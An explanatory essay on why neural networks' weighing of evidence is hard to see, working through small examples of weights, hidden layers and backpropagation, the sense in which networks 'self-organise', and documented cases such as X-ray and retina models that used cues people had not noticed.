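# Why the weighing of evidence inside a neural network is hard to see, and what self-organisation means for explaining it

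## How a neural network weighs evidence

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Such networks recognise handwriting and faces, flag suspicious payments and produce the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Gurney (2007), in *Neural networks for perceptual processing*, a network's processing ability lies in the strengths of the connections between its units. These strengths are numbers, and no person chooses them. A computer sets them through a training procedure called gradient descent, repeatedly shifting every number a little in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples, until the network's outputs come close to the right ones.

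Anyone who has a neural network's file can print every number in it, but usually cannot tell from those numbers alone which facts about a loan applicant or an X-ray counted towards the output, or why. Researchers call this opacity.

The arithmetic is easy, mostly multiplication and addition, and a reader can do all of it by hand in a very small network. Small networks are therefore a good place to look for the step where a reader can follow every number and still lose track of the evidence.

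### One neuron

The units are called neurons, after the nerve cells that loosely inspired them. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, a number that sets how strongly that input counts, then adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. In Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 version, the neuron passed on 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold and 0 if it did not. Frank Rosenblatt developed the idea into the perceptron in the 1950s. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of Michael Nielsen's online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes the perceptron as a device that makes decisions "by weighing up evidence".

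For a single neuron the phrase is accurate. Suppose a bank uses one neuron to estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. It has three inputs, each of them 1 if the statement is true of the applicant and 0 if it is false:

score = −1 + 2 × (missed payment) − 1.5 × (stable job) + 0.5 × (recent move)

The −1 is the bias, the point from which the score starts before any evidence comes in. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability of default:

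p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An applicant who has missed a payment, has recently moved and has no stable job gets a score of −1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and so a probability of 0.82. The same applicant with a stable job would score 0, which gives 0.5. The value that a neuron takes for one particular input, here 0.82, is its activation. (Some authors, Gurney among them, use the word for the sum before the final function.)

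The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of default, or the log-odds. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, p / (1 − p), and substituting the logistic formula for p simplifies this fraction to e^score. Each term in the score is therefore a change in log-odds. A missed payment adds 2, whatever else is true of the applicant, which multiplies the odds of default by e², or about 7.4. A recent move multiplies them by about 1.65 and a stable job by about 0.22. An applicant with none of the three has odds of 0.37 to 1. For the applicant above, the odds are 0.37 × 7.4 × 1.65, or about 4.5 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.82, as before. Statisticians call a shift in log-odds a "weight of evidence", and this neuron's weights are weights of evidence in that sense.

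A missed payment always adds 2 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the applicant's other evidence. It raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 for an applicant with nothing else on file, and from 0.08 to 0.38 for one with a stable job. The weight also describes only how the model treats a missed payment. It may be far too high as a measure of the actual risk, and the bank would learn that only from its repayment records.

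With a hard threshold instead of the logistic curve, a weight can even have no effect on the outcome. Nielsen's chapter gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to a cheese festival based on good weather (weight 6), a willing companion (2) and nearby public transport (2). At a threshold of 5, only the weather affects the decision. If the threshold drops to 3 and the weights stay the same, the companion and the transport together are enough for the person to go.

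Still, in all these cases a person can find out how an input counts by looking at the formula. Duede (2022) makes this point about linear regression, the standard statistical method of fitting a weighted sum to data, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. The terms in a regression equation correspond to things people have observed, and a reader can see from the equation how they are related.

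### What a hidden layer changes

A hidden layer is a row of neurons between the input and the output. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains that these layers are called hidden because the training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what the layers before it should do. Nobody assigns meanings to the hidden neurons in advance.

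Two hidden neurons are enough to break the simple reading of weights. Let a and b be two inputs, each 0 or 1, and let

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

The function max(0, …) passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. There are only four possible inputs.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
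| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding a raises the output from 0 to 1 when b is absent and lowers it from 1 to 0 when b is present. So the weight of a is +1 in one case and −1 in the other. Adding a changes the output every time, but its average weight is zero, which would wrongly suggest that a is irrelevant.

In the bank's terms, a might stand for a recent move and b for a new job. Either alone could suggest an unsettled life, but both together may just mean that the person moved for work. This is a sensible rule for a lender, but no single number attached to "recent move" can express it.

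Better weights in a single sum would not help. The textbook chapter fits a linear model, which is a plain weighted sum, to the same four cases. The best fit gives both inputs a weight of zero and outputs 0.5 for every case, because a linear model has to apply one fixed coefficient to a, while this task needs a coefficient that depends on b.

The cause is the max function, not the extra layer itself. Without it, and with all the other numbers unchanged, the output becomes (a + b) − 2(a + b − 1) = 2 − a − b, so each input always has a weight of −1. Gurney states the general result that a two-layer network of linear neurons reduces to a single layer. With the max function in place, h2 stays at zero until both inputs are present. Then it switches on, and because the output subtracts it twice, it exactly cancels h1's contribution. The network computes one weighted sum of a and b when h2 is off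 and a different one when h2 is on.

This small network can still be explained completely. The first hidden neuron counts how many of the two inputs are present, the second responds only when both are, and the output is 1 when exactly one is. But this explanation is a rule, and a person finds it by working through the cases and recognising the pattern.

The weights are a poor guide to how a network weighs evidence, partly because quite different weights can produce the same rule. If h1 = max(0, a − b), h2 = max(0, b − a) and the output is their sum, the outputs match the original network's in all four cases, but one hidden neuron now responds to a without b and the other to b without a. Multiplying the weights leading into h1 in the original network by ten and dividing the weight leading out of it by ten also leaves the output unchanged. The size of a weight inside a network therefore means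 little by itself. *Deep Feedforward Networks* adds that training would not usually find clean whole numbers like these, and that the solution it reaches depends on its starting values.

The hidden layer also discards some information. In the first network, h1 and h2 take the values 1 and 0 both for a alone and for b alone, so the output neuron receives the same values in either case. If an applicant asks whether the move or the new job counted against her, those values can't be used to tell which it was.

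### From two hidden neurons to billions of weights

Larger networks stack such layers. Neural Networks and Deep Learning explains that each neuron in the second layer weighs up the results of the first, and so can make a more complex and abstract decision. It weighs the activations of earlier neurons that nobody has named, rather than facts such as a missed payment or a stable job.

The weighted sums soon become too numerous to list. A modest network for reading handwritten digits might have 784 pixels as inputs, 30 hidden neurons and ten outputs, one for each digit. That makes 23,820 weights, and large current models have billions. If the hidden neurons use the max function, each is either on or off for a given image, and every combination of on and off gives its own weighted sum of the pixels. Thirty neurons allow up to 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion. Many of these will never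 occur, but the rest will not fit in a four-row table.

Size alone does not explain why a neural network's weighing of evidence is hard to see. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe a much older computation that is also too long for any person to check. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Color Theorem, which holds that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer that ran for more than a month to test 1,834 graphs. Yet at any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have named the graph under test and described the method of testing it, because the method was their own.

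A neural network could be trained to sort graphs by whether they can be coloured with four colours. Its users might know which graph it was processing, but in general they could not describe how it was evaluating that graph. Duede and Davey locate this problem in the trained network. The training procedure is perfectly transparent, and students in a first course often write their own version of it.

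The comparison seems right, and a long loan formula would illustrate the same point. Nobody could hold a weighted sum of a million terms in mind, but a clerk could look up any one term and explain it to the applicant. In a network with hidden layers, the clerk could look up a single weight but couldn't tell the applicant what it means.

A language model has the same ingredients, with some additions. Its inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), which the network converts into long lists of numbers, and its output is a score for every token that could come next. A close relative of the logistic function turns these scores into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' scores is again the log-odds of one against the other. At the last step, evidence therefore still adds up much as it does in the loan example. The earlier steps are harder to follow. In the transformer, the design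 that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models use, the network also computes from the text how strongly each earlier token counts when it processes the current one, which engineers call attention. In "she sat down on the river bank", the word "river" may count heavily when the network processes "bank", but in another sentence it may hardly count at all. The stored weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes these attention strengths anew for each text. The model then adds the token it has produced to its input and runs again, so a one-page answer takes several hundred runs.

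### What it means to call a network opaque

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science and was developed for computer simulations, not neural networks. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not yet know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and the weaker kind can end as the person learns more.

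Humphreys' definition depends on the word "relevant", whose meaning he lets vary with the kind of process. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention. If the relevant elements of a neural network are its weights and activations, the network is opaque only because there are too many of them to go through. If they include what counted as evidence and how, a person could know every weight and the network would still be opaque. The two-neuron example favours the second view, since somebody could memorise all its weights without noticing that the output means "exactly one of the two". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys' definition is too narrow, and it does look narrow if "knowing the elements" means only having a list of them.

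Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. If a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and its owner would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it.

Thomas Fel, who studies the internal workings of image-recognition networks, prefers to call them glass boxes rather than black boxes. "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he says in an interview in Lang (2026), *A Beautiful Puzzle*. His "yet" distinguishes his view from that of people who apply the stronger of Humphreys' two notions of opacity to networks. Duede, for example, treats a process as opaque when it is impossible for a scientist to know all the relevant factors, and counts deep networks among such processes. Fel has some reason for his optimism. He and his colleagues found that they could compress large vision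 models into surprisingly small repeating blocks without much loss of performance, which suggests that a shorter description of the computation exists, though people might not be able to read it. It is hard to dispute that today's large networks are opaque in the weaker sense. The claim that they must remain opaque is a prediction about what future tools can do, which the definition alone cannot settle.

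### Secrecy, lack of training and mismatch

Automated decisions are hard to understand for several different reasons, which public debate often treats as one. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three. A company or public authority may keep its system secret. The system may be open, but most people lack the training to read code or formulas. Or the computation, which adjusts many quantities at once to reduce an error, may not match the way people reason and attach meanings to things.

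The remedies differ accordingly. If the bank with the one-neuron formula refuses to publish it, a court or regulator can order it to. An applicant who has never heard of log-odds can then ask somebody who has, and nothing about the formula remains hidden. The same two steps do not resolve the mismatch that makes neural networks a distinct problem. Even an engineer who has a large network's file, its training code and a doctorate in the subject cannot explain why this applicant got this score.

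In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that conventional accounts of opacity, including Humphreys', attribute it to some limitation of the person looking. He argues that some cases of opacity in simulations and machine learning do not arise from such limitations. The two-neuron network partly supports his argument, because even a cleverer reader would not find one true weight of *a* when the network does not have one.

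## How training sets the weights, and in what sense a network organises itself

A bank would set a weight, such as 2 for a missed payment, by training the neuron on the records of past borrowers rather than choosing it by hand. Anyone with a calculator can carry out a step of that training.

### One step of gradient descent

Take a neuron with a single input, a missed payment, and no bias. Its weight starts at 0. The first record is of a borrower who missed a payment (input 1) and later defaulted (correct answer 1). The score is 0, so the logistic function gives a predicted probability of 0.5. The error, which is the prediction minus the correct answer, is −0.5. The update rule is

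new weight = old weight − learning rate × error × input

The learning rate is a small number that the engineer picks to keep the steps short. At 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) × 1 = 0.05. The same borrower would now get a probability of 0.512, and a second step would bring the weight to about 0.099.

The product of error and input is the gradient, the slope of a measure of error. The measure here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the neuron gave to the correct answer. A negative slope means that a larger weight would reduce this measure, so the rule raises the weight. Engineers call the measure the objective, and their choice of it affects every step. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used half the squared difference between prediction and answer, which in this example would have moved the weight only to 0.0125.

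A borrower who missed a payment but then repaid the loan lowers the weight again. If 73 in every 100 borrowers with a missed payment defaulted, the increases and decreases cancel out when the prediction reaches 0.73, at a weight of about 1. With one input, training produces a number that the bank can check against its own records.

### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose the bank adds a second input for whether the borrower applied at its station branch, and by chance everyone in the records who missed a payment applied there and nobody else did. Both weights start at 0, and both inputs are 1 for the first borrower. The prediction is again 0.5 and the error −0.5, so both weights rise to 0.05. They rise together at every later step too, because the rule uses only the inputs, which are equal, and the error, which is the same for both weights. The procedure therefore can't distinguish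 the cue the bank had in mind from the accidental one.

Training might end with both weights at 2. Borrowers with both cues then score 4, which gives a default probability of 0.98. A new applicant at the station branch who has never missed a payment scores 2, which gives a default probability of 0.88. Testing the neuron on more of the old records would not reveal the problem if the two cues also occur together in those records.

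The records determine only the sum of the two weights. The difference between the weights stays at its starting value, so if they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they remain 0.4 apart throughout training.

A single record that has one cue without the other makes a large difference. If a borrower from the station branch missed no payment and repaid the loan, and both weights are 0.05, the prediction is 0.512 and the correct answer is 0, so the error is positive. The weight for a missed payment does not change, because that input is 0, but the weight for the branch falls to about −0.001. The bank can therefore correct the fault by collecting such records, provided somebody suspects that the network is relying on the branch. Researchers have found accidental cues of this kind in many trained networks whose users did not suspect them.

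A general preference for small weights does not help. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. This technique, called weight decay, favours a small sum of squared weights. Two weights of 2 have a sum of squares of 8, while a 4 and a 0 have 16, so decay would pull the bank's neuron towards an even split between the real cue and the accidental one. Hinton noticed the same effect among hidden neurons, where two sometimes ended up doing one neuron's job, each with weights half the size.

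### How the error reaches hidden neurons

The bank's records contain no correct answers for hidden neurons, so backpropagation calculates how much the final error would change if a hidden neuron's activation changed slightly. Rumelhart and colleagues popularised the method, but Bishop, in *History and Philosophy of Neural Networks*, traces its use for neural networks to Paul Werbos's doctoral research in 1974 and notes that Yann Le Cun published it independently in 1985.

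Suppose a network has one input with the value 1, two hidden neurons that use the max function, and a logistic output neuron. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and 2, so their activations are also 1 and 2. The weights from them to the output are 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, and the prediction is 0.5. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

Each hidden neuron's share of the error is the output error multiplied by the weight that connects that neuron to the output. For the first neuron this is −0.5 × 2 = −1, and for the second it is −0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. A neuron that the max function has switched off gets a share of zero. The computer then applies the same update rule as before, but for the weights that lead into a hidden neuron, it uses that neuron's share in place of the output error.

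| Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| input to first hidden neuron | 1 | 1.1 |
| input to second hidden neuron | 2 | 1.95 |
| first hidden neuron to output | 2 | 2.05 |
| second hidden neuron to output | −1 | −0.9 |

All four changes increase the output, and the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.62. In a deeper network, the computer repeats the multiplication backwards, layer by layer, and adds up the shares where one neuron feeds several others.

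A share is a single number, calculated for each neuron on each example, that indicates whether the neuron should have been more or less active. It does not describe what the neuron should detect. Yet the procedure must determine when each hidden neuron is active, which, as Rumelhart and colleagues write, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

People still choose the architecture (how many neurons there are and which connect to which), the data, the objective, the optimiser (the update rule with its learning rate and other settings), and how to write the inputs and outputs as numbers. They do not choose the final value of any weight or what any hidden neuron responds to. They also cannot start every weight at the same value. Hinton points out that two hidden neurons with the same connections and weights would get the same share of the error at every step and never become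 different, so he started from small random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3.

### What early hidden layers came to represent

Rumelhart and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle, a task that no single weighted sum can do. One input alone gives no evidence either way. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network, which had two hidden neurons, had reached a solution that a reader can check. Within each hidden neuron, inputs in mirror positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero. The sizes of the three pairs are in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-patterns a different total that only its mirror image can cancel. The output neuron comes on when both hidden neurons are off. Training produced the ratio without anyone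 specifying it, and the mechanism is about as clear as one an engineer could have designed.

The same paper and Hinton's describe a larger experiment, in which a network completes statements such as "Colin has aunt …". The statements covered twelve relationships within two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input code did not indicate that Colin was English or that he belonged to the youngest generation. Signals from these 24 neurons had to pass through a group of only six hidden neurons. The researchers trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and held back the other four.

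After 1,500 passes, one of the six neurons mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another tracked the generation, taking an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Most of the six did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar activations, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. When tested on four facts held back from training, the network got all of them right in one run and three in a second run that started from different random weights. This is a very small test, but simple correlations between the first person and the answer would have favoured the wrong answer on all four facts.

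None of the six neurons coded a person's sex. This surprised Hinton at first, but he thought it was probably because every relationship word on the list already fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman whoever's aunt she is, so the sex of the first person adds no information. He expected more pressure to code sex if the list had included "spouse". Hidden neurons come to represent whatever reduces the error on the training examples. This overlaps with what people would mention about a relative, but here it didn't include sex, which is one of the first things they would mention.

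### The same behaviour from different weights

If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. Ten neurons can be ordered in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, so a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons has that many exactly equivalent arrangements. Adding a second hidden layer of ten neurons squares the number.

Those copies differ only in the order of their neurons, but networks trained from different random starts can differ in other ways too. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, looked at what such networks have in common. Their network, NETtalk, took in seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one, using 80 hidden neurons and 18,629 weights, including biases. Early in training it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the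 same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's transcribed speech, it got 95 per cent of the sounds right, and 78 per cent on a further 439 words from the same child.

To see what the hidden layer was doing, Sejnowski and Rosenberg took a version trained on 1,000 common dictionary words and calculated the average activation of each of the 80 hidden units for each of 79 letter-sound pairings. They then grouped the pairings with similar averages. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Within those two groups, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound. Three networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights, but their groupings were the same apart from some details.

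Single neurons were much less stable. One responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find neurons with the same function in different networks. The exact weights mattered little even within one network. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight had hardly any effect on performance, although the average weight was only about 0.8 in size. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that researchers should look for what stays constant in groups of neurons.

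That conclusion seems sound, but the split between vowels and consonants is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. The researchers had coded the correct sounds by how a speaker makes them, mostly with one set of properties for vowels (such as high or low) and another for consonants (such as nasal or voiced). The answers the network trained on therefore already contained the distinction. The family-tree experiment is more convincing in this respect, because its code for people contained no generations or branches.

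### Two senses of "self-organising"

Rumelhart and colleagues open their paper by recalling the "many attempts to design self-organizing neural networks", and they offer backpropagation as a method with the same aim. They use "self-organizing" loosely, since their network develops its own internal structure but receives the correct answer to every training example from outside. Other researchers have reserved the term for networks that adjust without any such answer or error signal.

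An early example in this stricter sense is Christoph von der Malsburg's 1973 model of the visual cortex, in which simulated cells came to respond to lines at particular angles because connections between active cells grew stronger. Kohonen (1982), in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, built on von der Malsburg's later work with David Willshaw. In a Kohonen map, a grid of neurons receives a stream of inputs. For each input the computer finds the neuron that responds most strongly, then shifts the weights of that neuron and its neighbours towards the input. The usual form of the rule, which Bishop gives, is

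new weight = old weight + α × (input − old weight)

where α is a small number that shrinks as training goes on. With α at 0.1, a weight of 0.2 that meets an input of 0.8 moves to 0.26. Kohonen's original version added α × input to the weights and then rescaled them to a fixed length. Neither version has a place for a correct answer, and Kohonen remarked that "no decision process or supervision is involved".

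Because training adjusts neighbouring neurons together, they end up responding to similar inputs. In one of Kohonen's experiments, ten neurons in a row received signals of random frequency and became ordered roughly by pitch. In one run the preferred frequencies rose along the row, with the last neuron out of order, and in another they fell. A map on a square grid can settle in eight equally probable orientations. Here too the result depends partly on chance. It also depends partly on Kohonen, who chose the grid and tried several neighbourhood sizes to see which gave the best order.

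Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, store patterns of +1 and −1 and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged one. The weight between two neurons is the number of stored patterns in which their values match, minus the number in which they differ. Learning again uses no error signal, but Bishop's description of it as "designing the weights" is reasonable, because a person picks the patterns and the formula gives every weight at once. The self-organisation is mainly in the activity, as the neurons switch between +1 and −1 until they settle into a stable pattern.

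Strictly self-organising networks can be quite easy to read. The weights of a neuron in a Kohonen map resemble the inputs it responds to, and a Hopfield weight is a count of agreements minus disagreements. So the lack of an outside teacher does not explain why trained networks are opaque. The hardest networks to read do have a teacher, and their hidden layers have adjusted in whatever way reduced the error. Large language models belong to this group. Nobody labels most of their training text by hand, but the token that actually comes next serves as the correct answer, and an error signal drives every step. They organise themselves only in the loose sense that their internal structure arises from adjustment to data and no designer laid it out part by part.

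The opacity of neural networks looks much more like a by-product of the method than its purpose. A sociologist at the University of York argues otherwise in an article that Engineers Ireland republished from The Conversation, claiming that the field has pursued unknowability from the start. His evidence includes a 1993 interview in which Kohonen said that a self-organising system "is my dream", and David Rumelhart's recollection that he and a colleague built models and "didn't understand why they worked". Neither remark shows that anybody wanted networks to be unknowable. Kohonen's example of a use for such a system was a monitoring panel that would show at once what condition an aeroplane or a nuclear power station was in. Hinton added weight decay so that people could interpret his weights, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg went to some trouble to find out what their hidden neurons did.

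### Grown, bred or built

People who work on AI now often say that networks are grown, not built. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes them as "grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge", and gives this as the reason nobody understands how language models work. The comparison is a fair description of the weights, because no engineer decided that a neuron in the family-tree network should track generations.

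The comparison is misleading if it suggests that people only water the plant and wait. They write the objective and choose the data, and both affect what grows. Adding one word, "spouse", to Hinton's list of relationships would probably have changed what his hidden neurons represented. A researcher with the same random start and the same data could also replay every step of the training, since, as Hinton notes, the learning procedure is entirely deterministic. (Whether that explains what the finished network does with a new case is another matter.)

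Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, wants to take the idea of growth more literally. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he suggests studying how a neuron's role builds up during training. A neuron might first respond to the letters "iy", as in "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain them. The two responses would seem unrelated to someone who examined the neuron only after training. The newsletter warns that Cammarata may be wrong about his finding or what it means, and the idea needs independent tests.

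His employer, Goodfire, wants to control the growth as well as study it. Its 2026 paper *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares present training to selective breeding, which is a better comparison than the plant. A breeder who selects for one trait gets others along with it, as the bank did with its station branch. Goodfire proposes "intentional design", in which engineers would inspect the changes each training example is about to make to the network and keep only the ones they want.

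The essay's example is a text in which a model does simple mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the update into labelled parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The features include pirate speech and others that nobody would have thought to look for, such as encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". Deleting the pirate part of the gradient does not work, because under continued training the network comes to express the same thing in another way. Goodfire writes that other algorithms allow the engineer to choose what the model learns, and that in its experiments on reducing false statements a related method kept working through billions of tokens of training.

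These are Goodfire's reports on its own methods. Its business is interpretability, and it announced a new round of investment in February 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that interpretability can steer training. It acknowledges that its present techniques shape "relatively simple behaviors" and that the labels on a network's parts can go out of date as the parts change during training. Tools used to train a network may also stop being an independent check on it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but says that all solutions to this problem are still hypothetical.

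Even so, the proposal is a serious objection to the view that people must accept whatever training produces. Its strength depends on how well the tools can identify and label what a network is learning. In the bank's case, somebody would also have to see "station branch" on the list and realise that it should not count.

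## Features that networks use and people had not noticed

Writers on artificial intelligence often claim that neural networks rely on features no human would ever identify. Several well-documented cases seem to support this claim, some much better than others. Some networks have relied on things that anybody could have seen, such as the grass beside a road, but that nobody had thought to check. Others can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which eye specialists cannot do. A few use patterns or methods that people had no name for.

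### Visible cues that nobody expected

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. He would steer for a few minutes while the network learned to match his movements to the view from a camera, and then let it steer by itself. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He later tested the network on many images and found that it had been using the grassy roadsides to judge the direction of the road. Grass and road had appeared together in its training, like the missed payment and the station branch in the bank's records, but the bridge had no grass beside it.

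A tag in the corner of some photographs caused a similar fault in an image classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two systems trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, and one system relied mainly on the tag to recognise horses. Cutting the tag out made the system much less likely to recognise the horse. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse".

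The system that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that works from statistics about small patches of an image, and not a neural network. Cutting out the tag hardly changed the output of the study's neural network, and heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an output, highlighted the horse and rider. But the neural network used blue padding at the edges of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so software padded the edges of the others, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Padding the images differently strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without spotting this, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

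Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answered questions about pictures by examining one small patch at a time. Asked whether a window had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. Bedrooms in its training pictures apparently tended to have drapes. Dhruv Batra, whose group built the network, said that machines pick up on "facts about the dataset" rather than facts about the world.

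Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much such a cue can matter in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested them on new patients from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. This area equals the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

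A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score is higher than either because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2 per cent of X-rays, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH). Many of the comparisons therefore pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not, and knowing the hospital is enough to get those right. Ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, without using the images, scored 0.861.

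To test whether the networks used this difference, the researchers assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied how common pneumonia was in each half. When 5 per cent of patients in each half had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two institutions and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at the two institutions but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

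The researchers also trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But on average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, and most of these regions contained no token. Zech and colleagues suspected that the network also used subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their images, but they did not identify those differences.

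The January 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists similar faults in many fields, such as language models picking up on patterns in the wording of prompts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.) The review calls the problem fundamental to how people train and test AI systems. Finding out how often trained networks have such faults would require examining a representative sample of them, because a list of cases does not show how common the faults are.

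### Sex in photographs of the retina

Features of the retina are harder to spot than grass and metal tokens, which are easy to see once somebody points them out. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks at Google on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They mainly wanted to predict the risk of heart disease, but the networks could also tell men from women. They did so with an AUC of 0.97 both for 12,026 people in a British research study and for 999 patients at American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease.

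The researchers looked for clues to what the networks used by showing three ophthalmologists 100 heatmaps for predictions of sex, without saying what the heatmaps were meant to explain. The doctors agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 per cent of cases and blood vessels in 71 per cent. This is weak evidence about the networks that scored 0.97, because the heatmaps came from separate, smaller networks. A heatmap also shows only where a feature lies, so the feature could be the disc's size, colour or shape, or something else in the same place.

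In 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in a letter that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others soon did, so the effect seems real, but their scores were lower than Google's 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.93, although its images came from the same British study that Google had used. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.80 on 135,667 photographs from a more varied group of hospital patients.

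A group at the University of British Columbia then tried to turn the network's ability into knowledge that people could use. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female retinas using only healthy eyes, so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. They studied its heatmaps and other visualisations and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. On 100 new photographs, nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant. With that many guesses, some could have passed by luck, so the researchers tested the nine on another 400 photographs, and five were significant again. The blood vessels in male eyes had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area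 around the optic disc was darker in men.

The researchers then asked 26 ophthalmologists to tell male from female eyes. At first, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 non-experts. They improved a great deal after a short training session on the new features, so they had missed the difference mainly because nobody had told them where to look.

It is less clear that networks use these five features. The researchers confirmed that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, but that does not show that the network's output depends on the differences. Their network, trained on about 3,300 images, was also much weaker than Google's networks, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.97. Some of that gap may come from features that the smaller network never learned.

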